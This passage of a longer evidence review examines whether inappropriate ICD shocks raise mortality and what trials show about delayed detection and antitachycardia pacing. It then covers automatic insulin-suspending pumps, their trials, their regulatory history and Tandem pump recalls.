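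A shock could plausibly do harm by temporarily weakening the heart's pumping, and Poole and colleagues suggest this may matter most in vulnerable patients who receive several shocks. One cohort that Fleeman and Aleong cite seems to support this, with a hazard ratio of 1.6 after one inappropriate shock and 3.7 after five. But in SCD-HeFT, further inappropriate shocks added no detectable risk. Even a rising risk wouldn't prove that the shocks cause harm, because patients with more shocks also tend to have more AF.

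The other explanation is that AF both triggers the shock and accompanies a failing heart. The most direct evidence comes from a study of 1,411 patients, also in Fleeman and Aleong's review, that separated inappropriate shocks by cause. Multiple shocks due to AF were associated with a higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.4), while shocks due to a faulty lead weren't. Both kinds of shock deliver the same current, but a faulty lead doesn't indicate how sick the heart is. This makes it more likely that the shock is mainly a marker of a sicker heart, although a study with few lead failures could miss a modest harm.

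### What would separate cause from marker

Adjusting for how sick patients were at the start isn't enough to show whether the shocks themselves raise mortality, because atrial fibrillation (AF) or worsening heart failure may appear years later, shortly before the shock. Larsen, Evans and colleagues (2011), in *Shocks burden and increased mortality in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients*, adjusted for baseline risk with a standard heart failure score. A better comparison would use the defibrillator's recordings to match patients with equally fast and frequent AF, some of whom got a shock only because their doctor had set a lower threshold.

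Researchers cannot ethically assign patients to needless shocks, but they can randomly assign device settings that produce fewer of them. One such trial, MADIT-RIT, found fewer deaths with these settings, but they changed pacing as well as shocks. A trial that isolated the effect of the shocks would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of patients would get an inappropriate shock, the shock doubles their risk of death, and 20% of the other patients die during the trial. Preventing every inappropriate shock would then lower deaths from 22% to 20%, and a trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

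The PRAETORIAN trial is far too small to show whether inappropriate shocks increase mortality. Over its full follow-up, 125 people died in the subcutaneous group and 123 in the transvenous group, although the subcutaneous group had more inappropriate shocks. Even if each of those extra shocks had doubled the risk of death, the 2.4-percentage-point difference in shocks would have added only about 0.6 points to a mortality of 26%.

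Trials of defibrillation testing can also help show whether shocks cause harm. During some implant operations, the doctor starts VF on purpose to check that the device's shock can stop it. The PRAETORIAN-DFT trial randomly assigns patients to have a subcutaneous ICD implanted with or without this test, to find out whether doctors can safely skip it. If mortality were the same in both groups, that would be evidence against serious harm from a single shock, but not from repeated shocks to a failing heart.

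## Waiting longer and pacing first before giving a shock

An ICD can be ready to treat a fast rhythm about five seconds after it starts. For years doctors programmed the devices to act nearly that quickly. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that fast treatment at fairly low heart rates was necessary to prevent sudden death, even though it caused more inappropriate shocks. Randomized trials have since tested programming the devices to wait longer before treating, or to try antitachycardia pacing (ATP) before giving a shock. The evidence is stronger for waiting than for pacing.

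### How long the device waits

Many ICDs wait until a set number of recent intervals between heartbeats are short, such as 18 of the last 24 or 30 of the last 40. At 240 beats a minute each interval lasts a quarter of a second, so 18 intervals take 4.5 seconds and 30 take 7.5.

| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 18 intervals | 30 intervals | 60 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
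| 200 | 5.4 seconds | 9 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 240 | 4.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 300 | 3.6 seconds | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |

The last column is an experimental setting. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch safety study that enrolled 60 patients and programmed their ICDs to wait for 60 of 80 intervals. In one patient, a VT lasted more than 30 intervals and then stopped by itself, so the usual long setting would have treated it needlessly.

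Counting beats makes the wait shorter for faster rhythms, which also give the patient less time before fainting. A timer in seconds doesn't adjust this way, so doctors who use a timer choose a different duration for each range of heart rates.

### MADIT-RIT

MADIT-RIT, the best-known trial of waiting longer before treatment, used timers. It randomly assigned 1,500 people who were at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia but had not had one to three ways of programming their new ICDs. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* lists the waiting times.

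| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

In every zone that allowed treatment, the ICD paced first and gave a shock only if pacing failed. If the trial's ICDs used the standard logic of Boston Scientific, which funded the trial, the timer started only after eight of ten intervals between beats were fast. At 240 beats a minute this takes two seconds, so a conventional device would act after about 3 seconds and a delayed one after about 14.

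The next table shows the results. The hazard ratios compare each group with conventional programming, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Inappropriate shocks | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| Appropriate pacing | 111 | 38 | 20 |
| Hazard ratio, first inappropriate treatment | 1 | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
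| Hazard ratio, death | 1 | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |
| Hazard ratio, first faint | 1 | 1.32 (0.71 to 2.47) | 1.09 (0.58 to 2.05) |

High-rate programming cut inappropriate treatment by 79%, and delayed programming cut it by 76%. These effects are large, with narrow margins of error, and nobody seriously disputes them. They may not apply to people with permanent atrial fibrillation, who are especially prone to inappropriate treatment, because the trial excluded them.

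Deaths were 55% lower with high-rate programming than with conventional programming. They were 44% lower with delayed programming, but the confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase, so chance could explain the difference. The interval is that wide mainly because only 71 people died. The hazard ratios imply roughly 35 deaths with conventional programming, 16 with high-rate and 20 with delayed. A difference of about four deaths between the last two groups is too small to conclude that a higher threshold saves lives and a longer wait doesn't.

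### Why deaths fell

Avoiding needless shocks can't explain much of the fall in deaths. High-rate programming led to 17 fewer inappropriate shocks and about 19 fewer deaths than conventional programming, so almost every avoided shock would have had to be fatal to account for much of the difference. Appropriate shocks did not differ significantly between the groups.

Pacing changed far more than shocks did. The American College of Cardiology's review suggests that inappropriate pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought, although the trial couldn't separate the effects of pacing from those of shocks.

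Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, examined the 71 deaths. Patients had a higher risk of death after an appropriate shock (hazard ratio 6.32) or after inappropriate treatment, whether shock or pacing (2.61). Those who received only appropriate pacing had no extra risk (1.02), but the interval of 0.36 to 2.88 is too wide to rule out serious harm. After adjustment for these treatments, patients with conventional programming were still twice as likely to die as those with high-rate programming, so the treatments don't explain the whole difference. Only 40 of the 71 deaths were definitely cardiac, and part of the difference is probably due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) called the result "hypothesis generating".

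### Other trials of waiting

ADVANCE III tested a shorter delay in a broader group of 1,902 people with new ICDs, about three-quarters of whom had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. It compared ICDs set to respond after 30 of 40 fast intervals with ICDs set to respond after 18 of 24, the count that the SCD-HeFT devices used. The ICDs counted beats at 188 a minute or faster, so the longer setting added at most about four seconds.

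Setting the devices to wait longer cut treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patients a year, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014). Most of the reduction was in pacing. Shocks fell by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 41% reduction to a 1% increase. Patients with the longer setting also had fewer hospital stays (42.1 against 51.7 per 100 patients a year). Death rates were similar, at 5.5 and 6.3 per 100 patients a year. The American College of Cardiology suggests that this trial and MADIT-RIT may disagree on mortality because their delays were too different, but a chance finding of fewer deaths in MADIT-RIT would also explain the disagreement.

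MADIT-RIT left out single-lead ICDs, which can't compare the rhythms of the heart's chambers. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) covers the 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-lead ICDs. Their devices gave 112 treatments with the longer detection setting and 257 with the shorter one, so the benefit of waiting doesn't seem to depend on a second lead.

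An earlier study, PREPARE, programmed 700 patients' defibrillators with settings that included waiting until 30 of 40 heartbeat intervals were at or above a rate of 182 beats a minute. In the first year 9% had a shock, compared with 17% of 689 patients from two older trials, according to Mastenbroek and colleagues. The comparison wasn't randomized, and because PREPARE changed several settings at once, it can't show how much the wait contributed.

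*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs ignored every rhythm below 220 beats a minute. The devices delivered appropriate treatment at a rate of 3.5% a year and inappropriate treatment at 2%. The registry's investigators attributed no deaths to the programming, but they had no control group.

### Why waiting works, and when it can fail

Many VTs stop by themselves within seconds. The clearest evidence comes from PainFREE Rx II, a trial in which some ICDs were set to shock fast VTs without pacing first. The median charging time was 3.3 seconds, and 34% of the episodes ended while the device was still charging, according to Mastenbroek and colleagues.

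A longer wait gives the patient more time to faint. In both MADIT-RIT and ADVANCE III, fainting was more common with the longer waits, though not by enough to rule out chance. In ADVANCE III, the rate was 3.1 per 100 patients a year with the longer wait and 1.9 with the shorter one. If that difference is real, the longer setting causes about one extra faint a year among 100 patients and spares them 25 treatments. That looks worthwhile, but one faint while driving could do more harm than many bursts of pacing. The review *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* reports that pooled analyses of the randomized trials found lower mortality and no increase in fainting.

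An ICD with a threshold of 200 beats a minute won't treat a slower VT, such as one at 180, however long it lasts. The same review cites case reports in which undiagnosed slow VT led to worsening heart failure, respiratory failure and acute liver failure.

The most serious danger is that the device never finishes detecting VF. An ICD can miss small VF waves, which makes the rhythm look slower, and enough missed waves reset the timer. For example, if resets happened at random, once every ten seconds on average, a 1-second timer would still finish in little more than a second, but a 12-second timer would take about 23 seconds on average. MADIT-RIT kept the wait at 2.5 seconds for rates of 250 beats per minute or more, which protects most people in VF. But if the device misses enough waves, it may classify VF as a slower rhythm and apply the longer wait.

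In the editorial that accompanied MADIT-RIT, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty and acknowledged that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". He thought the overall benefit justified this, and the mortality figures so far support his view. But only about 1,000 people in MADIT-RIT had the restrained settings, for an average of 1.4 years, and few of them can have had VF in that time. A trial of this size could easily miss a failure that affects one patient in several hundred.

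### How pacing stops a fast rhythm

VT often arises around a scar, such as one left by a heart attack. An electrical wave circles a loop of surviving muscle, and each lap sets off a heartbeat. Muscle that has just fired must recover before it can fire again, so at any moment the loop has a stretch of recovering muscle behind the wave and a stretch ahead of it that is ready to fire.

A pacing pulse that reaches the part of the loop that is ready to fire starts two new waves in opposite directions. One collides with the circulating wave, and both die out because each runs into muscle that has just fired. The other travels around the loop in the original direction. If it meets muscle that is still recovering, it dies out too, and the VT ends. Otherwise it becomes the new circulating wave, and the next pulse may end the VT instead. A burst contains several pulses because the electrode usually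 sits some distance from the loop, and the first few may not reach it early enough.

Healio's *Burst of antitachycardia pacing prior to ICD shock lowers risk* (2024) describes a typical burst as eight beats paced at 88% of the interval between VT beats. For a VT at 200 beats a minute, the device sends a pulse every 264 milliseconds, or about 227 a minute, for about two seconds.

Pacing does little to stop VF, in which many disordered waves replace the single loop of VT. It can also make VT worse if a pulse sends the wave into a shorter, faster loop or breaks it up into VF.

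Doctors therefore program a sequence of treatments for each rate zone, an approach called tiered therapy. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese registry study, describes at least three rounds of pacing before a shock in the VT zone and at least one in the VF zone. In ADVANCE III, ICDs treated rhythms between 188 and 300 beats a minute with a single burst of pacing while the capacitor charged, and treated faster rhythms only with shocks. Pacing during charging doesn't delay the shock if the burst fails.

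### How often pacing succeeds

PainFREE Rx II, which began in 2001, was the first randomized trial to compare pacing with shocks as the first treatment for fast VT. *Quality of Life in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reports that the trial assigned 313 people to pacing and 321 to shocks, and that pacing ended 229 of 284 episodes, or 81%. Mastenbroek and colleagues give a success rate of 73%, which is probably lower because it adjusts for patients who had many episodes. Among patients with fast VT, quality of life improved more in the pacing group. Success rates in later trials were lower.

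| Trial | Wait before pacing | VT episodes that ended after pacing |
|---|---|---|
| PainFREE Rx II | 18 of 24 intervals | 73% |
| ADVANCE III, standard setting | 18 of 24 intervals | 63% |
| ADVANCE III, long setting | 30 of 40 intervals | 52% |
| APPRAISE ATP | Modern, longer settings | 54% |

The older figures for pacing success probably include VTs that would have stopped anyway. In PainFREE Rx II, 34% of episodes in the shock group ended before the shock. If the same share in the pacing group would have ended without treatment, then 66 of every 100 episodes needed treatment and pacing stopped 39 of them, or 59%, which is close to the later results.

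A second explanation is that a VT becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Arenal, Proclemer and colleagues (2016), in *Different impact of long-detection interval and anti-tachycardia pacing in reducing unnecessary shocks*, had this concern before they analyzed the ADVANCE III episodes. Pacing ended 130 of 208 fast VTs (63%) with the standard setting and 72 of 138 (52%) with the long one. If the 70 fewer episodes with the long setting were all VTs that stopped during the longer wait, and pacing would otherwise have been credited with ending them, success would have fallen to 60 of 138, or 43%. It fell only to 52%, so the drop can be explained without any harm from waiting. The first shock after failed pacing also worked at least as well with the long setting, in 58 of 64 episodes against 61 of 78.

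The same data show the separate effects of waiting and pacing. With the standard setting and no pacing, all 208 episodes would have led to a shock. Waiting longer reduced this to 138, and pacing reduced it to 66. Arenal and colleagues conclude that most patients could have both the longer wait and pacing. A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes none of the VTs that ended after pacing would have stopped during charging.

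Some manufacturers are instead making their devices pace earlier. *Early is on time* (2025) examines a Biotronik feature that paces once 12 of 16 intervals are fast if the rhythm is regular, which takes about three seconds at 240 beats a minute. Earlier pacing makes sense if it is harmless and works better. A higher success rate alone would be weak evidence for it, because early pacing also treats more episodes that are about to stop on their own.

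### Pacing against shocks alone

APPRAISE ATP tested whether pacing is still worthwhile when ICDs wait longer. In *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, Schuger, Joung and colleagues assigned 2,595 people who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia to one burst of pacing before any shock, or to shocks alone. Neither the patients nor the doctors judging the results knew which setting each patient had. Over an average of 38 months, 129 people in the pacing group and 178 in the shock-only group had a first shock (hazard ratio 0.72).

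After five years, 14.6% of the pacing group had received a shock, against 19.4% of the other group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024). Doctors would have to switch on pacing in about 21 people for one of them to avoid a shock over that period. Claudio Schuger, who led the trial, told Healio that he had expected the two strategies to be equivalent, and that the benefit of pacing was much smaller than doctors had believed.

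The total number of shocks did not differ significantly, at 12.3 per 100 patients a year with pacing and 14.9 without. Pacing prevented a first shock in some people, but the few whose ICDs intervened often still received many shocks. Pacing sped up the VT in 3.7% of cases. The pacing group also had more VT or VF storms (clusters of episodes in a short time), with 5.3 per 100 patients compared with 2.3 in the group without pacing. The American College of Cardiology suggests that accelerated VTs may have caused some of these storms, which would help explain why the total number of shocks did not fall significantly.

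More people died in the pacing group (15.1% against 13.5%; hazard ratio 1.15, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.41). Chance could explain this, but Schuger told Healio that a similar signal had appeared in other ICD programming trials over 20 years. He added that most of the deaths were unrelated to device treatment. The American College of Cardiology's review of MADIT-RIT also mentions a trend toward higher mortality with pacing in PainFREE Rx II, though Mastenbroek and colleagues report only that there was no difference in that trial.

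Other evidence suggests that pacing is not harmful. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in which mortality was 20% higher after arrhythmias that needed a shock, but not after those treated by pacing. This may only mean that the arrhythmias that pacing can stop occur in healthier hearts. *Myocardial Minimal Damage After Rapid Ventricular Pacing* reports a randomized test in 150 people receiving an ICD, half of whom had two bursts of pacing during the operation. Blood levels of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, rose no more in the paced group than in the other. Direct injury to the muscle is therefore an unlikely explanation for any harm from pacing, but the test can't show what happens when pacing accelerates a real VT.

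One burst of pacing seems worth having in an ICD that can provide it, but does not seem to be a strong reason to choose such a device.

### ICDs that cannot pace

A subcutaneous ICD can't deliver antitachycardia pacing, so it has to shock a ventricular tachycardia (VT) that pacing might have stopped. In the PRAETORIAN trial, pacing ended 46% of VT episodes in patients with transvenous ICDs, according to *Modular heart rhythm management*. Only 54 of the 423 patients (13%) received appropriate pacing within five years, so most people who give up the feature would not have used it in that time.

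People with a subcutaneous ICD who turn out to need pacing may not have to replace their device. Boston Scientific's EMPOWER is a leadless pacemaker, a small capsule that a doctor places inside the heart. The subcutaneous ICD detects the VT, signals the capsule to pace, and gives a shock if pacing fails. The MODULAR ATP trial tested this combination. Schuger told Healio that doctors shouldn't implant both at once in people who have never had a dangerous arrhythmia, and should add the pacemaker only when a patient proves to need it. Only 13% of PRAETORIAN's transvenous group ever used pacing, so implanting both from the start would expose about seven people to the risks of a second device for each one who benefited.

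### Who sets the delay, and when

The doctor sets an ICD's wait before treatment when the patient receives the device and can change it at any later clinic visit. The manufacturer's starting values remain in place unless the doctor changes them. When ADVANCE III was published, MDedge reported criticism of the "out of the box" settings on some makes.

Four professional societies agreed on 32 programming recommendations in 2015, according to the *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020). The update covers settings for each manufacturer's devices. These matter because companies detect arrhythmias differently, so a wait that is safe in one make may not be safe in another.

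Several sources show what restrained programming looks like in practice:

- The doctors in *Selvester Score May Be a Predictor of ICD Therapies* required a fast rhythm to last at least 6 to 12 seconds, or at least 30 intervals, and switched on both pacing and the tests that separate VT from upper-chamber rhythms.
- The American College of Cardiology's review of MADIT-RIT advises doctors to consider a single treatment zone from 200 beats a minute for people who have never had a dangerous arrhythmia, with pacing before a shock.
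- The Japanese registry study says that, after MADIT-RIT, the recommended VF zone started at 200 to 250 beats a minute. In the VT zone, from 170 beats a minute, the ICD was to wait 60 seconds or only record the rhythm.

People who have already had a sustained VT may need a lower heart-rate threshold for treatment. In ADVANCE III, doctors added a zone for slower VT if a patient had a record of it, and matched the treatment to that rhythm. Waiting seems to help this group too. Among the 477 ADVANCE III patients who received an ICD after a dangerous arrhythmia, the longer wait before treatment reduced the number of treatments by 25%.

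Older devices are harder to bring up to date. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that far more people already have ICDs programmed before the trials were published than receive a new one each year. Changing the settings takes no surgery, but until someone does, the device keeps the waiting time a doctor chose years earlier.

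## Pumps that may only stop insulin

Insulin pump software gained its automatic functions in stages, whereas an ICD can shock a patient from the day a doctor implants it. The first systems on sale that changed a dose without asking the user could only stop basal insulin, the steady background flow. They stopped it when a sensor showed low glucose and restarted it later.

### Why stopping came first

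The argument for this order is that too much insulin does harm faster than too little. Too much can kill a sleeping person within hours, because they may not notice the symptoms or eat sugar. Some people get no warning even when awake, a condition called impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, which raises the risk of severe low glucose six-fold (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in type 1*). A short gap in insulin raises glucose slowly, and the person can usually correct it in the morning.

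A device that can only stop insulin also limits the damage from a wrong sensor reading. Suppose a sensor shows 60 mg/dL when the true value is 160, and the pump stops for two hours. A person who needs one unit an hour misses two units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a typical figure for an adult, glucose ends up about 100 mg/dL higher than it would have been. That is too high, but it isn't an emergency. If the software could also add insulin, a falsely high reading could lead it to deliver several extra units, which nobody can remove from the body.

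Jennifer Sherr and colleagues tested unnecessary pauses in insulin delivery in *Safety of Nighttime 2-Hour Suspension of Basal Insulin in Pump-Treated Type 1 Diabetes Even in the Absence of Low Glucose* (2014). They stopped basal insulin for two hours on randomly chosen nights and found no clinically important rise in ketones, the acids that build up in DKA. This supports letting a pump stop insulin automatically if the pause is short and the pump restarts by itself.

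### Two rules, and one night under each

Threshold suspension stops basal insulin when the sensor reading falls to a preset limit. The pump sounds an alarm, and if the user ignores it, the pump stays off for up to two hours and then returns to its programmed rate, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review covering children and adolescents.

Pumps with predictive suspension stop insulin based on a glucose forecast. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in Basal-IQ, a system from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care. The software extends the recent glucose trend 30 minutes ahead in a straight line. It stops basal insulin if the forecast is below 80 mg/dL or the current reading is below 70. The pause lasts between five minutes and two hours, and ends as soon as glucose starts to rise. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G lets the user set a low limit.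 It stops insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of that limit and the software forecasts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of the limit in 30 minutes.

In this example, which ignores the sensor's lag, a person's basal rate is too high for the night. At 1:00 a.m. their glucose is 130 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, so glucose drops a further 30 mg/dL, assuming that the fall slows evenly and ends an hour after the pump stops.

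| Pump | Insulin stops | Glucose at that time | Lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic suspension | Never | – | Below 40 soon after 2:30, still falling |
| Threshold suspension at 70 mg/dL | 2:00 | 70 | 40, at 3:00 |
| Predictive suspension (Basal-IQ rule) | 1:25 | 105 | 75, at 2:25 |

The threshold pump prevents the worst outcome, but unless the alarm wakes the person, glucose still falls to a level at which many people are confused or unconscious. The predictive pump stops insulin 35 minutes earlier, and the person never goes low. It also restarts after about an hour, while the threshold pump may stay off until 4:00.

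*Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy in the prevention of hypoglycemia* reported similar results from a small experiment. When researchers raised six people's basal rates overnight, the group's average lowest glucose was 49 mg/dL without predictive suspension and 70 mg/dL with it. In 13 people who exercised, the difference was only about 2 mg/dL, which chance could explain. Exercise can lower glucose too quickly for a pause in basal insulin to compensate.

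The pauses cause little hyperglycemia. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* covers 52 predictive suspensions in ten people, none accompanied by low glucose. They lasted 41 minutes on average. Among the 35 pauses that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a measurable turning point, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL.

### What the trials found

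| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result, with suspension against without | Severe low-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE In-Home (threshold) | 247, three months | Same pump and sensor, no suspension | 1.5 against 2.2 low-glucose events a week at night | 0 against 4 |
| Ly and colleagues (threshold) | 95, six months | Pump without a sensor | 9.5 against 34.2 moderate or severe events per 100 patient-months, adjusted | Part of the main result |
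| PROLOG (predictive) | 103, three weeks on each system | Same pump and sensor, no suspension | 2.6% against 3.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL | 0 against 1 |

ASPIRE In-Home enrolled people with type 1 diabetes who had documented low glucose at night. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, combined the depth and length of each episode into one measure, which was 37.5% lower with suspension. After the 1,438 nighttime pauses that ran for the full two hours, average glucose was 93 mg/dL, so the pauses did not generally leave people with high glucose. All four severe events happened in the control group, but that would happen in about one in 15 trials even if suspension made no difference. Medtronic, which makes the pump, funded the trial.

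Ly, Nicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of sensor augmented insulin pump therapy and automated insulin suspension*, studied people with impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, who have severe events often enough for a trial to measure. They randomly assigned 46 people to a pump with threshold suspension and 49 to a pump alone. The adjusted rate of moderate and severe hypoglycemic events was 3.6 times higher with the pump alone (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.5).

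That result depends heavily on the adjustment. By chance, the suspension group started with a far worse record than the control group, 175 events against 28, and it still had more events during the trial, 35 against 16. A group with an unusually bad record also tends to improve without treatment. According to *Design and rationale of the IN CONTROL trial*, the benefit was no longer statistically significant when two participants with very high starting rates were excluded. The control group also had no glucose sensor, so the sensor's readings and alarms, rather than suspension, may have prevented some of the events.

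In PROLOG, which Forlenza, Li and colleagues published in 2018, each participant used Basal-IQ for one period and an ordinary sensor and pump for the other. Basal-IQ reduced time below 70 mg/dL from about 46 minutes a day to 37. It turned the pump off for an average of 104 minutes a day, yet time above 180 mg/dL did not increase. The participants spent little time below 70 mg/dL to begin with, which limited how much they could improve.

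The best evidence on severe hypoglycemia with predictive suspension comes from SMILE, a six-month trial of the MiniMed 640G in 153 people at high risk. The control group had 18 severe events and the suspension group had three. As in the trial by Ly and colleagues, the control group had no continuous sensor. Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension*, later analyzed who benefited most.

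Nobody developed DKA in ASPIRE In-Home, PROLOG or the trial by Ly and colleagues. But participants in these trials used suspension for only about 59 person-years in total, so the true rate could be as high as about five cases per 100 people a year. Some trials ran longer, but *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* found only 11 studies of suspension, with 1,130 participants in all and none longer than a year. Manufacturers funded five of them. The argument that suspension doesn't cause DKA therefore depends more on physiology, and on experiments like Sherr's, than on counts of cases.

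### Why Europe had them first

Medtronic began selling a threshold-suspend pump, the Paradigm Veo, in Europe in 2009. FDA approved the US version, the MiniMed 530G, in September 2013 for people aged 16 and over. To sell a pump in Europe at that time, a manufacturer needed an independent body to certify that it was safe and performed as claimed, but did not have to run a controlled trial showing that patients did better. FDA put the combined system in class III and required premarket approval, with clinical evidence for the sensor, software and pump working together. The research charity JDRF campaigned in 2011 for FDA to move faster.

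FDA was concerned that a falsely low reading could stop insulin a person needed, and that users might pay less attention to their glucose if they expected the pump to protect them. In November 2012 the agency published final guidance on "artificial pancreas" systems, its term for pumps controlled by a glucose sensor. The guidance distinguished systems that only suspend insulin from those that keep glucose within a range and those that aim for a single target. It asked companies to test a system first in a research clinic, then under supervision in a less controlled setting, and finally at home. Companies could use computer simulations in place of animal studies, draw on foreign data and choose among several measures of benefit.

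A company could show that low glucose became less common with a suspend-only system while HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, did not get meaningfully worse. ASPIRE In-Home followed this design, and the change in HbA1c, its main safety measure, was similar in both groups.

Predictive suspension also reached other countries before the United States. Medtronic launched the MiniMed 640G in Australia and Europe in 2015, while FDA approved Basal-IQ, for people aged six and over, in June 2018. By then FDA had approved a pump that could raise basal insulin as well as stop it, so US approvals did not strictly progress from devices with less control over insulin to devices with more.

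### When a pump stops by mistake

Stopping insulin appears safe when the software does it because glucose is low, but a pump can also stop because it wrongly detects a fault in itself or loses power. Four recalls of Tandem products involved such stops, and FDA put all four in its most serious class. Some of the affected pumps run software that can also raise doses, but these faults only stopped insulin.

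| Product and year | Fault | Injuries reported | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| t:connect phone app, 2024 | Drained the pump's battery | 224 | 0 |
| t:slim X2 pump, 2025 | Faulty speaker wiring | 59 | 0 |
| Mobi pump, 2025 | False detection of a motor failure | 4 | 0 |
| Mobi pump, 2026 | False detection of a blocked tube | 1,248 | 0 |

The newest recall, from November 2026, has by far the highest count, with 1,248 serious injuries reported as of October 28. Pumps check for an occlusion, a blockage that keeps insulin from reaching the body, and stop delivery when they detect one. If the blockage is real, stopping does little harm, and the alarm prompts the user to change the tubing. Certain Mobi pumps raised the alarm when nothing was blocked, causing the insulin shortage the alarm is meant to warn about. Delivery stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery,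 according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which reports FDA's announcement. Tandem recommended removing the identified pumps from use and sent new instructions to owners of all other Mobi pumps.

The earlier Mobi recall involved the small motor that makes the pump vibrate during alerts, not the one that delivers insulin. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) explains that the software monitors the current through this vibration motor. If the software wrongly judged the current to be out of range, the pump shut down completely and also stopped receiving sensor readings. A pump with a broken vibration motor could presumably still deliver insulin. Stopping it could be justified because the user might miss a later alarm, but the pump could instead continue at a fixed basal rate and warn the user by sound. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump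 malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 devices were affected.

According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the phone app repeatedly crashed and the phone relaunched it. The repeated Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down. Tandem released a correction in March 2024, but some users still had the problem, and it released another version in August.

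The four recalls account for about 1,500 reported injuries and no reported deaths, which fits the idea that people usually have time to respond to a lack of insulin. The counts don't show how often injuries occur, and they depend on what each company calls an injury. For the speaker fault, Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) reported 700 confirmed adverse events, which it defined as confirmed high glucose or a need for medical intervention, but only 59 injuries.

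### How a pause becomes ketoacidosis

Duration matters most, because a pump user who gets no insulin is at risk of DKA within hours. Predictive suspensions averaged 41 minutes in the small study above, and the software caps them at two hours. The stop after a false occlusion alarm has no such cap. If the alarm sounds at 11 p.m. and the user sleeps until 7 a.m., the pump delivers nothing for eight hours.

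Short pauses can add up to the same shortage. If a pump repeatedly stops for an hour and then runs for half an hour after the user restarts it, it delivers only a third of the basal insulin, even though each pause alone would be harmless. When FDA announced the false occlusion recall, it warned specifically about repeated alarms that users don't address promptly. People who have already dismissed several false alarms may also respond more slowly to the next one.

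The third factor is an alarm that nobody hears. The speaker fault was especially dangerous because one broken part could stop the insulin and disable both warnings that it was missing. The speaker is part of the alarm, and Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies entries from FDA's records, lists the fault as one that "prevents audible alerts" as well as stopping insulin. The pump also lost its connection to the glucose sensor, so it could not warn the user later that glucose was rising.

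Because the sensor may still work, FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the t:slim X2 passed on Tandem's advice to turn on phone notifications and run the sensor manufacturer's app as a second alarm. For the battery fault, users were to charge the pump to full or nearly full before sleeping. Tandem also planned a software update for the t:slim X2 that would detect a failing speaker earlier and make the pump vibrate persistently. This would give a sleeping user another chance to wake up, but the user would still have to switch to another way of taking insulin.

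## Pumps that also give insulin, and their dosing errors

In 2016, the FDA approved the first pump that could add insulin as well as stop it. An extra dose cannot be taken back, so the software has to keep any single error small while still giving enough insulin to be useful.

### How the software works out a dose

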